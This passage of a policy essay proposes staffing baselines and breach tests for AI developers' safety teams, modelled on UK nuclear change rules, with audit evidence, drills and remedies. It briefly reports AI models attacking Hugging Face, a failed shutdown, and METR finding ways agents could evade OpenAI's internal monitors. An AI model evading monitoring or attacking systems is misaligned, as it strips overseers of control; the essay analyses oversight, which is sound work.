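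A developer could get most of the benefits of both approaches by separating where people work from who manages them. Evaluators and monitoring staff would sit with the research teams, attend their meetings and see their data, while the risk executive would set their pay and confirm or lift the delays they imposed. The risk executive would need direct access to test results and logs so that research managers could not control the evidence. Evaluators would in effect have two bosses, who might compete for their time. The baseline could settle many of those disputes because it would state how many hours each required test needs.

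## When a cut breaches the baseline

A cut is any change that lowers safety capacity relative to the work. Capacity includes people, competence, reserved compute and decision authority. A developer has a shortfall when any of these is below the required level. A breach is a shortfall that leaves a safety claim unsupported, with no adequate compensating measure in place.

A monitoring team that needs 14 people can be cut from 16 to 15 without having a shortfall, and it can have a shortfall without a cut if it has only ever had 12. In the second case, whether the team is also in breach depends on what the company does about the gap. If the vacancies are in detection software, for example, the company could limit its agent to tasks that the existing software can monitor until it fills the posts.

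An unsupported claim may still be true. If the only person who can test a model for biological risk leaves before doing so, the model may be harmless, but the company no longer has grounds to say so. An assessor can therefore find a breach before anything has gone wrong.

A company could also close a shortfall by withdrawing the claim. This is legitimate if the company also changes its conduct. A developer that stops promising overnight monitoring and takes its agent offline at night needs fewer people. If the agent keeps running overnight, the risk that the monitoring was meant to address remains.

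### How nuclear operators grade changes

Licence Condition 36 requires operators to classify changes by their safety significance but lets them choose the grades. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives an example with four categories.

| Category | Possible effect of a badly planned or executed change | Examples | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety, on and off the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of an important safety function; sale of a site | The company submits the change in writing and waits for ONR's agreement |
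| 2 | Significant reduction in safety across much or all of a site | Significant reduction in a team with a safety role; new shift patterns | The company gives at least 20 working days' written notice, and waits for agreement if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | Minor reduction in safety in one plant or department | Small reduction in a team; transfer of responsibilities between departments | The company enters the change in a register, which inspectors sample |
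| 4 | Negligible | Staff leaving after a project ends | Same as category 3 |

The company has to grade the severity of a change without counting any planned precautions. Otherwise a manager could propose to cut half a team, promise to train replacements, and call the change minor. Nobody senior would then check whether the training had happened.

Scrutiny inside the company also rises with the grade. Changes in the top three categories need a documented reason, a risk assessment and an implementation plan. The top two also need board or executive oversight, and approval from someone who understands their full implications. In the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's version of the scheme, a line manager can approve a change with an insignificant effect, but someone independent still reviews the grade. If a change borders two categories, ONR expects the company to choose the higher one.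 It also expects few changes to reach the top category.

Companies write the 20-day notice period into their own procedures, and ONR's right to call in a change under those procedures is an administrative arrangement with no formal legal basis. ONR does have the legal power to order a halt, but it expects to use it rarely. An AI developer and its auditor could already agree on a similar notice period, but the auditor would have no legal power to order a halt.

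### Small changes, long absences and tolerated gaps

Grading changes by size gives companies an incentive to split a large change into small ones. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and expects a company's procedures to prevent it. A company may still carry out a large reorganisation in stages, but it should first assess the combined risk in an overarching proposal and then assess each stage.

Unrelated changes can also add up, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum distinguishes this from salami slicing but still wants operators to consider the cumulative effect. It suggests that a committee periodically review all the changes, including those too small to have come before it individually.

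Absences longer than four weeks need a formal risk assessment because the utilisation factor covers only short ones. ONR treats long-standing vacancies the same way. A temporary arrangement to cover either should have a fixed duration and an exit strategy, so that it doesn't become permanent by default.

A like-for-like replacement needs a change assessment in three cases: when a contractor replaces an employee, when several changes affect the same area, and when the replacement alters other people's responsibilities. For example, an AI developer might replace five of its eight evaluators within a month. Even if each newcomer were as well qualified as their predecessor, the team would have lost most of the people who remembered why the last model's results were hard to interpret.

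Even if an operator has contingency measures and a credible recovery plan for a shortfall, inspectors consider whether it can justify continuing its activities in the meantime. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum notes that a weakness that goes unfixed over time may indicate that the baseline is wrong. For example, if two posts have been empty for two years and all the work has still met its standard, the baseline may have been too high.

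Operators don't always follow these procedures. The forum reports that many assessments still take place after the change, because senior managers don't understand the process or their part in it. AI developers, which have no comparable licence or inspections, should expect at least as much difficulty.

### A test for AI developers

No AI rule appears to define when a staffing cut goes too far. The following test is a construction from the nuclear rules. An assessor, who could be a company manager, an auditor or a regulator, would answer six questions before a change took effect:

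1. Which roles does the change affect, including roles in other teams that would pick up the work?
2. Which safety claims depend on those roles?
3. Is the remaining capacity enough for the work the company now plans?
4. Does the change create a singleton or give anyone conflicting roles?
5. How much have earlier cuts already taken away since the last approved baseline?
6. Is a compensating measure already working?

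There are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| No breach | Every affected role still meets its required level, including any deputies and independent checks that the baseline calls for |
| Managed shortfall | Something is missing, but a working measure keeps every affected claim supported, and a named person has a dated plan to close the gap |
| Breach | At least one claim has lost its support, and no working measure makes up for it |

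A compensating measure, such as holding back a release, works immediately. A promise to hire someone belongs in the recovery plan because it does nothing until the person arrives and can do the job. The assessor should repeat the test when the date in the recovery plan arrives, because otherwise a managed shortfall could last indefinitely.

The company could use grades like those used in the nuclear industry to decide who runs the test. A manager might need ten minutes to confirm that a departing contractor's project is finished. A plan to outsource all biological risk testing would justify weeks of work by someone outside the company.

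### Five invented cases

A shortfall caused by a hiring freeze is easy to miss because nobody leaves. If the invented developer freezes hiring at eight evaluators and doubles its releases from six to 12 a year, it has half the evaluators it needs. The shortfall begins with the new schedule and becomes a breach when the company first approves a release using incomplete tests. If managers instead hold each model until its tests are finished, the shortfall is managed, but the company will release only about six models a year, so the realistic recovery plan is to change the schedule. A procedure triggered only by reorganisations would not cover this case. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum includes new initiatives that significantly increase workload among the changes to consider, and a developer could likewise require an assessment of every new release schedule.

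Losing the only expert in a domain is more obvious but leaves less time to respond. Suppose the company's one fully trained biological risk evaluator resigns with two weeks' notice, five weeks before a launch. The baseline requires two and the second is still in training, so the company was already short. A contract biologist could interpret the results, but nobody left at the company could judge the contractor's work. Only holding the launch is certain to work from the first day. If the company launches anyway, it is in breach. Models it has already released are less of a problem, because the evaluator tested them before leaving and their next tests may be months away.

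The forum concedes that a company may be unable to approve a change in advance when someone leaves at short notice. A developer can prepare by stating in the role's baseline entry that it will not release a new model while nobody competent holds the role.

Suppose the company has grown to nine releases a year and 12 evaluators, and wants to replace four of them with AI agents. Agents can lower the required staffing level but don't count as staff, so the company has to show that it now needs only eight people. The yearly workload is 432 person-weeks, and eight people supply 291. If checking the agents' work takes a fifth of the time they save, the agents have to take over at least 41% of the testing. At 50%, the company needs eight evaluators and meets the baseline, provided each domain keeps enough specialists, but at 40% it needs nine and is one short.

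Those figures are too close for a forecast to settle the matter. ONR mentions shadow working, in which people try out a planned arrangement before relying on it. The developer could have the agents and all 12 evaluators test the same model, compare the results, and let the four evaluators go only if the agents did well enough. It would also have to avoid a conflict of roles, such as using a model to grade its own safety tests. If the four evaluators left before the comparison, the assessor should find a breach at the next release that depended on the agents' unproven work.

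The timing of a cut can matter a great deal when teams borrow compute. In an earlier example, the company reserved 331 chips for four weeks of release tests and 254 for monitoring. If a product team borrows 200 of the test chips between releases and returns them on time, there is no shortfall. If it borrows them for the first two weeks of testing, 30% of the tests will be unfinished on launch day. This would be a managed shortfall if the company delayed the launch by nine days, and a breach if it launched on time. Borrowing the monitoring chips would be a breach within minutes unless the company first stopped the agents those chips monitored.

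The last hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff, needs 80, and treats any cut of up to 10% as minor. It makes three such cuts.

| After | Staff | Cut from previous level | Cut from approved baseline | Compared with the 80 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 90 | 10% | 10% | 10 spare |
| Second cut | 81 | 10% | 19% | 1 spare |
| Third cut | 73 | 10% | 27% | 7 short |

An assessor who compared each cut only with the previous level would approve all three. Measured from the approved baseline, the company has lost 27% of its safety staff and is seven people short. It is in breach unless compensating measures cover the work those seven would have done. An assessor who measures from the approved baseline could still find the problem too late, because the spare people may not be interchangeable. The first cut might have removed the only deputy in cybersecurity while leaving ten spare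 people elsewhere.

The company could hide the whole sequence by lowering the required level after each cut. ONR wants operators to update their baselines as they reorganise, so a legitimate update can look much like a disguised cut. The assessor should accept a lower requirement only if the company has less work to do or a proven way to do it with fewer people. The assessor should also compare against the last baseline that someone independent approved. If the comparison covered only a fixed 12 months, a company could make a cut every 13 months and the cuts would never be added together.

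### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A reorganisation can weaken safety work without removing any jobs. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of its models attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

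OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a team still exists.

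OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the wider restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Such integration could be an improvement if, for example, a biological risk specialist now learns of a new model's abilities weeks earlier.

The test for a breach doesn't depend on whether the team still exists. When a team is split up, the subject leads presumably continue to assess their own areas, so the roles most at risk are those that belonged to the group as a whole. Somebody has to apply the same standard in every domain, look for dangers that fit none of them, and consider how risks combine. For example, a model might be moderately good at both hacking and improving AI systems. Each lead could reasonably call it acceptable, but somebody else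 would have to assess what it could do with both abilities.

Jain may make a combined assessment, or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may, since it reviews evidence from across the company. But a reporting line shows only who manages the leads, not whether anyone has the time and expertise to do this.

The split may also have reduced the time people spend on preparedness. If ten people worked on it full-time and now spend 30% of their time on their new teams' other projects, preparedness work has lost the equivalent of three full-time staff. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

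A possible conflict of roles predates the split. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) described the company's structure in July. If that structure still applied in August, the preparedness leads reported through Jain to someone who also ran research. ONR warns that a board can lose independent advice when a company moves its head of safety off the executive team or board, so an assessor should ask whether Jain has the same access to senior leaders as the previous head.

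The assessor would also have to count OpenAI's earlier changes. Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026) reported in February that the company had ended its Mission Alignment team, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists departures of safety leaders. Some of these changes may not be cuts, because a competent successor can keep a role going. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

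Under the nuclear categories, the split would fall between a transfer of responsibilities between departments (category 3) and a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities (category 2). The borderline rule would put it in category 2. Notice of a change at the end of July would then have been due in early July, before the Hugging Face break-in, and the break-in would have given the company good reason to reconsider the plan during the notice period.

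Public information is not enough to say whether OpenAI breached a baseline, and it had no published baseline to breach. The following facts would settle the test:

- the preparedness roles before and after July, and who holds each one
- the share of their time those people can spend on the work
- who makes the combined assessment, and whether they have done so for a model since the split
- who checks each lead's conclusions, and who manages that person
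- whether the new owners had taken over before the old arrangement ended
- whether the planned tests have since finished on time

There is no breach if every role has a competent owner with enough time and an independent check, even if the team no longer exists. The shortfall is managed if the Safety Advisory Group is doing the combined assessment until someone permanently takes it over. There is a breach if nobody is doing the assessment and OpenAI is relying on it to release models, even if a Preparedness team still exists.

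### Where assessors would disagree

Assessors should usually agree on whether there is a shortfall, because they only have to compare two recorded levels. They will disagree more often about whether there is a breach. If the invented developer drops from eight evaluators to seven, it has a shortfall. One assessor might conclude that seven people can still do the tests properly, while another might point out that the company's own estimate ran as high as 12. The quality of the next round of tests would be better evidence than further argument about the estimate.

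Grading staffing changes is harder for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear operator can use its safety case to estimate how far an accident would spread. An assessor who imagines the worst possible misuse of a frontier model could put almost any change in the top category, making the grades useless for deciding what to examine first. Linking the grade to the dangerous capabilities the company has already found would be more practical. Losing a cybersecurity evaluator would then rank higher at a developer whose model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability than at one whose models are poor at hacking.

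Two assessors might also disagree about a compensating measure. Suppose an outside laboratory tests a model for four days while the company's specialist is away. That may be enough if the model is a small update to one the laboratory already knows, but not if it can do things no earlier model could.

Assessors will probably disagree most about teams that a company splits up. People who work together notice things that no list of roles would cover. An assessor who values this will see the Preparedness reorganisation as a loss, while one who worries more about isolated safety teams will see it as a gain. They could agree beforehand to measure, for example, how many days a worrying result in one domain takes to reach the leads of the others.

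### False alarms and missed breaches

An assessor has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop a change. Let *p* be the probability that the change would cause a breach, *F* the cost of stopping a harmless change, and *M* the cost of missing a breach. Stopping the change is cheaper on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives:

**stop the change if p > F ÷ (F + M)**

If a missed breach is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the assessor should stop any change with more than a 5% chance of causing a breach. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. Nobody can measure this ratio, *M*, precisely for a frontier model, but assessors who use the formula have to state how much worse they think a missed breach would be.

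A low threshold produces many false alarms because most changes are harmless. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes a year, of which ten would cause a breach. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will raise 28 flags, 19 of them false. If each flag stopped a change for four weeks, the company would delay harmless changes by 76 weeks in total. If each flag led first to a one-day review, the reviews would take 28 days of work, and only the changes that still looked dangerous would have to wait.

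False alarms also make developers less safe. A developer may urgently need to move evaluators to an incident, and waiting for approval could do more harm than the temporary gap in testing. Managers who find the test slow will be tempted to reorganise first and do the paperwork later. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum wants operators to approve low-grade changes promptly and with minimal bureaucracy.

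The threshold should be lowest for cuts that are hard to reverse. A company that wrongly delays a layoff by 20 working days pays the affected staff for about one extra month. If it wrongly goes ahead, it may need many months to find and train replacements, and it will lose some of what the old staff knew. Lending an evaluator to another team for two weeks is much easier to undo.

Even a good test will miss some breaches, so the company should keep watching its workload indicators after a change. ONR also suggests keeping a change reversible for a while if the consequences could be serious. An AI developer that replaced evaluators with agents could keep the departing staff on contract until the agents had tested their first model and someone had checked the results.

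## What evidence a regulator or auditor would need

A regulator is a public authority that can compel a company to hand over information and punish it for breaking the rules. An auditor gives an opinion under a contract and sees only what the company has agreed to show. If a developer refuses to hand over its night rotas, a regulator can order it to, but an auditor can only withhold a favourable opinion or resign. Either could apply the breach test if it could get the necessary facts.

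### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer claims that two people are always watching its AI agent. An assessor could check this in four ways.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Role register, rotas, log-ins, compute logs | Who should have been on watch, and whether anyone logged in | Whether they knew what to look for |
| Performance indicators | Age of the oldest unread alert | Whether the team is keeping up | Why it is falling behind |
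| Confidential interviews | Conversations with people who work nights | Pressure to dismiss alerts, or duties nobody wrote down | How common a problem is, if few people speak |
| Live tests | A staged attack at 3 a.m. | Whether people and software respond | Whether they would respond as well next time |

Records are most convincing when they come from different sources. A rota is only a plan, so the assessor should compare it with the log-ins that the monitoring software stores automatically. The assessor can also use compute logs to confirm that the tests ran in full. ONR's *LC36* (2021), an earlier edition of its inspection guide, advises inspectors to pick a sample of organisational changes from the operator's register. They then check each change's justification, plan and oversight, and whether the operator finished the actions it had promised. An auditor of an AI developer could do the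 same with a list of the developer's reorganisations.

A headcount is the easiest record to manipulate. Suppose the invented developer that needs eight evaluators loses three and gives three product testers the title "safety evaluator". The list still has eight people on it, but the tests need 288 person-weeks a year and the five real evaluators can supply only 182, so time records would reveal a large gap. The auditor could also ask three of the eight, chosen at random, to explain the last test they ran. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the three would be a relabelled tester.

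If the newcomers do run tests, but badly, the hours will add up and only a check of their competence will expose the problem.

### Indicators for an AI developer

ONR suggests using work backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work to measure whether an organisation has enough people, has the right competence and is achieving safety. A single measure doesn't always show which of these is lacking. For example, a backlog can mean that a team is too small or that its members lack the skills to work at the expected pace. The next table shows how this approach could apply to AI developers.

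| Target | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people | Required evaluations unfinished two weeks before a planned release; weekly hours of people on watch | Releases that went ahead with evaluations unfinished |
| Right competence | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find | Test results the company later had to correct |
| Safety achieved | Share of staged attacks that staff and monitors stop | Harmful incidents that the monitors missed |

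The same measure can be leading (a warning) or lagging (a record), depending on which failure the company wants to prevent. The number of evaluations unfinished at release is a leading indicator of harm by the model, but it comes too late to prevent a badly tested launch. Counting unfinished evaluations two weeks before the planned release gives managers time to add staff or postpone it.

A company can also use progress so far to forecast a delay. The invented developer's release tests take 48 person-weeks, which eight evaluators can supply in six weeks. After three weeks they should have done half the work, or 24 person-weeks. If they have done only 16, the tests will take nine weeks in total at that rate, and the company knows three weeks before the planned launch that testing is on course to finish late.

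The third target is the hardest to measure because staged attacks test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so a developer might stop every one and still miss a new kind of attack. Lagging indicators are therefore a useful check on leading ones. If the monitors stop 95% of staged attacks but miss most real incidents, the staged attacks are too easy.

A team can clear a testing backlog by dropping tests, so the auditor should read each indicator alongside a second one that would reveal this kind of manipulation. For backlog size, the second indicator could be the share of tests required by the company's safety framework that the team ran.

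ONR also lists indirect signs that an operator is unable or unwilling to pay for safety:

- vacancies that stay open
- posts held by people who are not yet fully qualified
- delayed maintenance
- job cuts with no matching fall in workload

An inspector who finds such signs looks for other explanations, such as a shortage of qualified candidates. The same caution makes sense for AI, where two empty posts in biological risk evaluation could mean that managers froze the budget or that few people can do the job. The auditor could ask how many candidates the company interviewed and what it offered them.

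### Drills and trial requests to halt a run

A live test can expose faults that don't appear in any document. A drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the shutdown failed in September.

In an incident drill, the auditor stages an alert, preferably at night, and times each step until someone confirms that the model has stopped. To test whether evaluators have the authority to halt a run, an evaluator formally requests a hold on a small training run, and only the board and the risk executive know that it is a test. The auditor sees how long managers take to comply and whether anyone presses the evaluator to withdraw the request. The company should choose a run that it can restart from a saved copy, so that it loses hours of work rather than weeks.

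Drills are better at finding failures than at proving reliability. An emergency stop that works 90% of the time will still pass three drills in a row 73% of the time. An auditor would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the stop works at least 90% of the time, which would take more than seven years of quarterly drills. A developer can run thousands of automated checks on the shutdown software, so it should save its few human drills for the steps that depend on people.

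A trial request also can't recreate the pressure of a profitable launch. Managers who readily pause a small run might resist pausing a large one, so the auditor should also look at how the company handled real requests, including any that an executive overruled.

### Proposals for internal and third-party audits

An internal audit function reports directly to a company's board on how well the company manages its risks. Such functions are standard at listed companies and financial firms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that checks at frontier developers went beyond specific technical claims to cover how the whole company was run. It sets out design options at three levels. The last column of this table adds questions an auditor might ask about a safety baseline.

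| Level | What the audit covers | How fast findings go out of date | Question about the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous-capability tests and safeguards | Quickly | Did competent people finish the required tests? |
| System | Monitoring, access controls, incident response | Moderately | Are the people and chips for monitoring in place? |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, powers to override | Slowly | Who can hold a release, and has anyone overruled them? |

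Gomez and colleagues rate governance findings as the most stable because companies rarely change their governance structures. That may be too optimistic for frontier developers, given that OpenAI put safety under a research executive and reorganised its Preparedness team in the same month. Staffing changes even faster, so checking a baseline would probably require one of the paper's more frequent options: quarterly cycles, rapid reviews after a particular event or continuous auditing.

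A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees can see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, but may find it harder to criticise the company's leaders. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This arrangement would suit a baseline because any competent auditor can compare a rota with log-in records, but only a biologist can judge whether somebody is able to evaluate biological risk.

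Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent outsiders audit the company as well as its models. They argue that an auditor who examines only one component can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors would have access to staff interviews and to records of compute allocation and governance, which together cover much of what a baseline would contain. Access to the most sensitive material could be limited to a few members of the audit team, working on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

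The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and assess risks across the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at level 1 might accept the list of eight evaluators, while one at level 2 could check it against time records.

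Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its conditions and lapse when they are no longer met. For example, an opinion on a baseline might be valid only while the company has at least two qualified biological risk evaluators and releases no more than six models a year. A resignation that left fewer than two evaluators, or a seventh release in a year, would then trigger a new review without anyone having to decide that the old one was out of date.

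Independence is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The proposal calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

### METR's access to OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes what outsiders could learn with unusually deep access. Two researchers, one each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks from 21 July red-teaming the systems. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and the instructions for its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

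METR's main finding was that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents was incomplete. It estimated that 75% to 94% of the activity of the more capable agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found ways agents could, in principle, have avoided monitoring. OpenAI has said that it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

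The review did not assess staffing, but it shows why an auditor can't judge a monitoring team from its rota. Even a fully staffed team can't review alerts about activity the monitors never see. The width of the estimate also suggests that some facts are hard to establish even with access to the code. METR published its findings on 22 October, three months after the date they apply to, and OpenAI had changed the system by then.

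The review took two people three weeks. Those six person-weeks are an eighth of what the hypothetical developer uses to test a single release, so staff time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to similar reviews of other safety functions.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Their access looks narrower than he promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments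 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. By early December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

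The public knows about this dispute partly because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Any contract to audit a baseline should include that right. Otherwise, readers of a favourable opinion could not tell whether the auditor had checked the rotas and found no problem or had never seen them.

### Staff who can speak freely

Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. ONR advises inspectors to speak to board members or executives, the person responsible for Licence Condition 36, managers, and the workforce. An auditor at an AI developer could ask who has the power to hold a release, and put that question to a director, the risk executive and an evaluator. If they give three different answers, the documented line of authority isn't working in practice.

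On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

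The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

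The public facts don't show who is right. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and an auditor's presence doesn't entitle staff to share anything they like. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so a cautious employee might now tell an auditor less than the rules allow.

The rules for the November assessments add to the difficulty. Employees can speak freely to Apollo only if OpenAI has approved them beforehand. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is reasonable to require independent evidence, because an employee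 may be mistaken or hold a grudge, but requiring OpenAI's approval for a conversation is more damaging because the company then knows who talked.

Whistleblower law may not fill the gap. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's special protection for risk staff covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, while the EU Code covers reports to the competent authorities. Neither list includes private auditors. California's protection also applies only to reports of a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, so a report that a team is two people short might not qualify. It probably would if the company had promised those two positions in its published framework, because breaking that promise would be a violation.

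An audit contract could specify what staff may tell the auditor and require a board committee to approve any discipline connected with an interview. The auditor could interview everyone on a team so that nobody stands out. This won't protect anonymity when only one person does a particular job. If one person does all the biological risk evaluation, for example, any criticism of the biological tests points to them. In such cases, the auditor should use the interview to decide which records to examine, and base the published finding on those records.

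### Remedies

An assessor who finds a problem needs a proportionate response. The remedies below run from the mildest to the most severe.

| Remedy | When it fits | Who could impose it on an AI developer now |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan with dates | A managed shortfall | Nobody has a clear power over staffing, though the European Commission could press for a plan |
| Limits on new work, such as no new agents until the monitoring team is at its required level | A shortfall that outlasts its recovery plan | The European Commission, perhaps, by restricting a model |
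| Hold on a release | A breach affecting a model that is about to launch | The European Commission, presumably only for the EU market |
| Financial penalty | Concealment or repeated breaches | The European Commission and California; New York from January 2027 |

An auditor can't impose any of these but can recommend them to the board, and the company could agree in the contract not to release a model without a favourable opinion. Customers could also add pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, so a bad opinion could lose a company government sales.

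California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a developer could save by cutting safety staff. Removing five people from a monitoring team, at $500,000 each, would save $2.5 million a year. The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Kodama and Chen note that California can also penalise false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that advertised round-the-clock monitoring but left the positions unfilled might therefore be liable even if its framework never mentioned staffing.

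OpenAI has further obligations that its competitors don't share. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure, they secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when making safety and security decisions. An attorney general could try to use this to challenge a cut to safety made to save money, though it is unclear what remedy would follow.

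A hold on release is usually a better remedy for a breach than a fine, because it takes effect immediately and lasts only until the company restores the missing capacity. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. A limit on internal work would be more useful against dangers of that kind, though American states have no evident power to impose one and the Commission's market powers may not cover it.

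No AI authority appears to have the power to halt a reorganisation, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can. A regulator that objects to a staffing cut can act against the model or the company's finances, but by then the staff may already have left.
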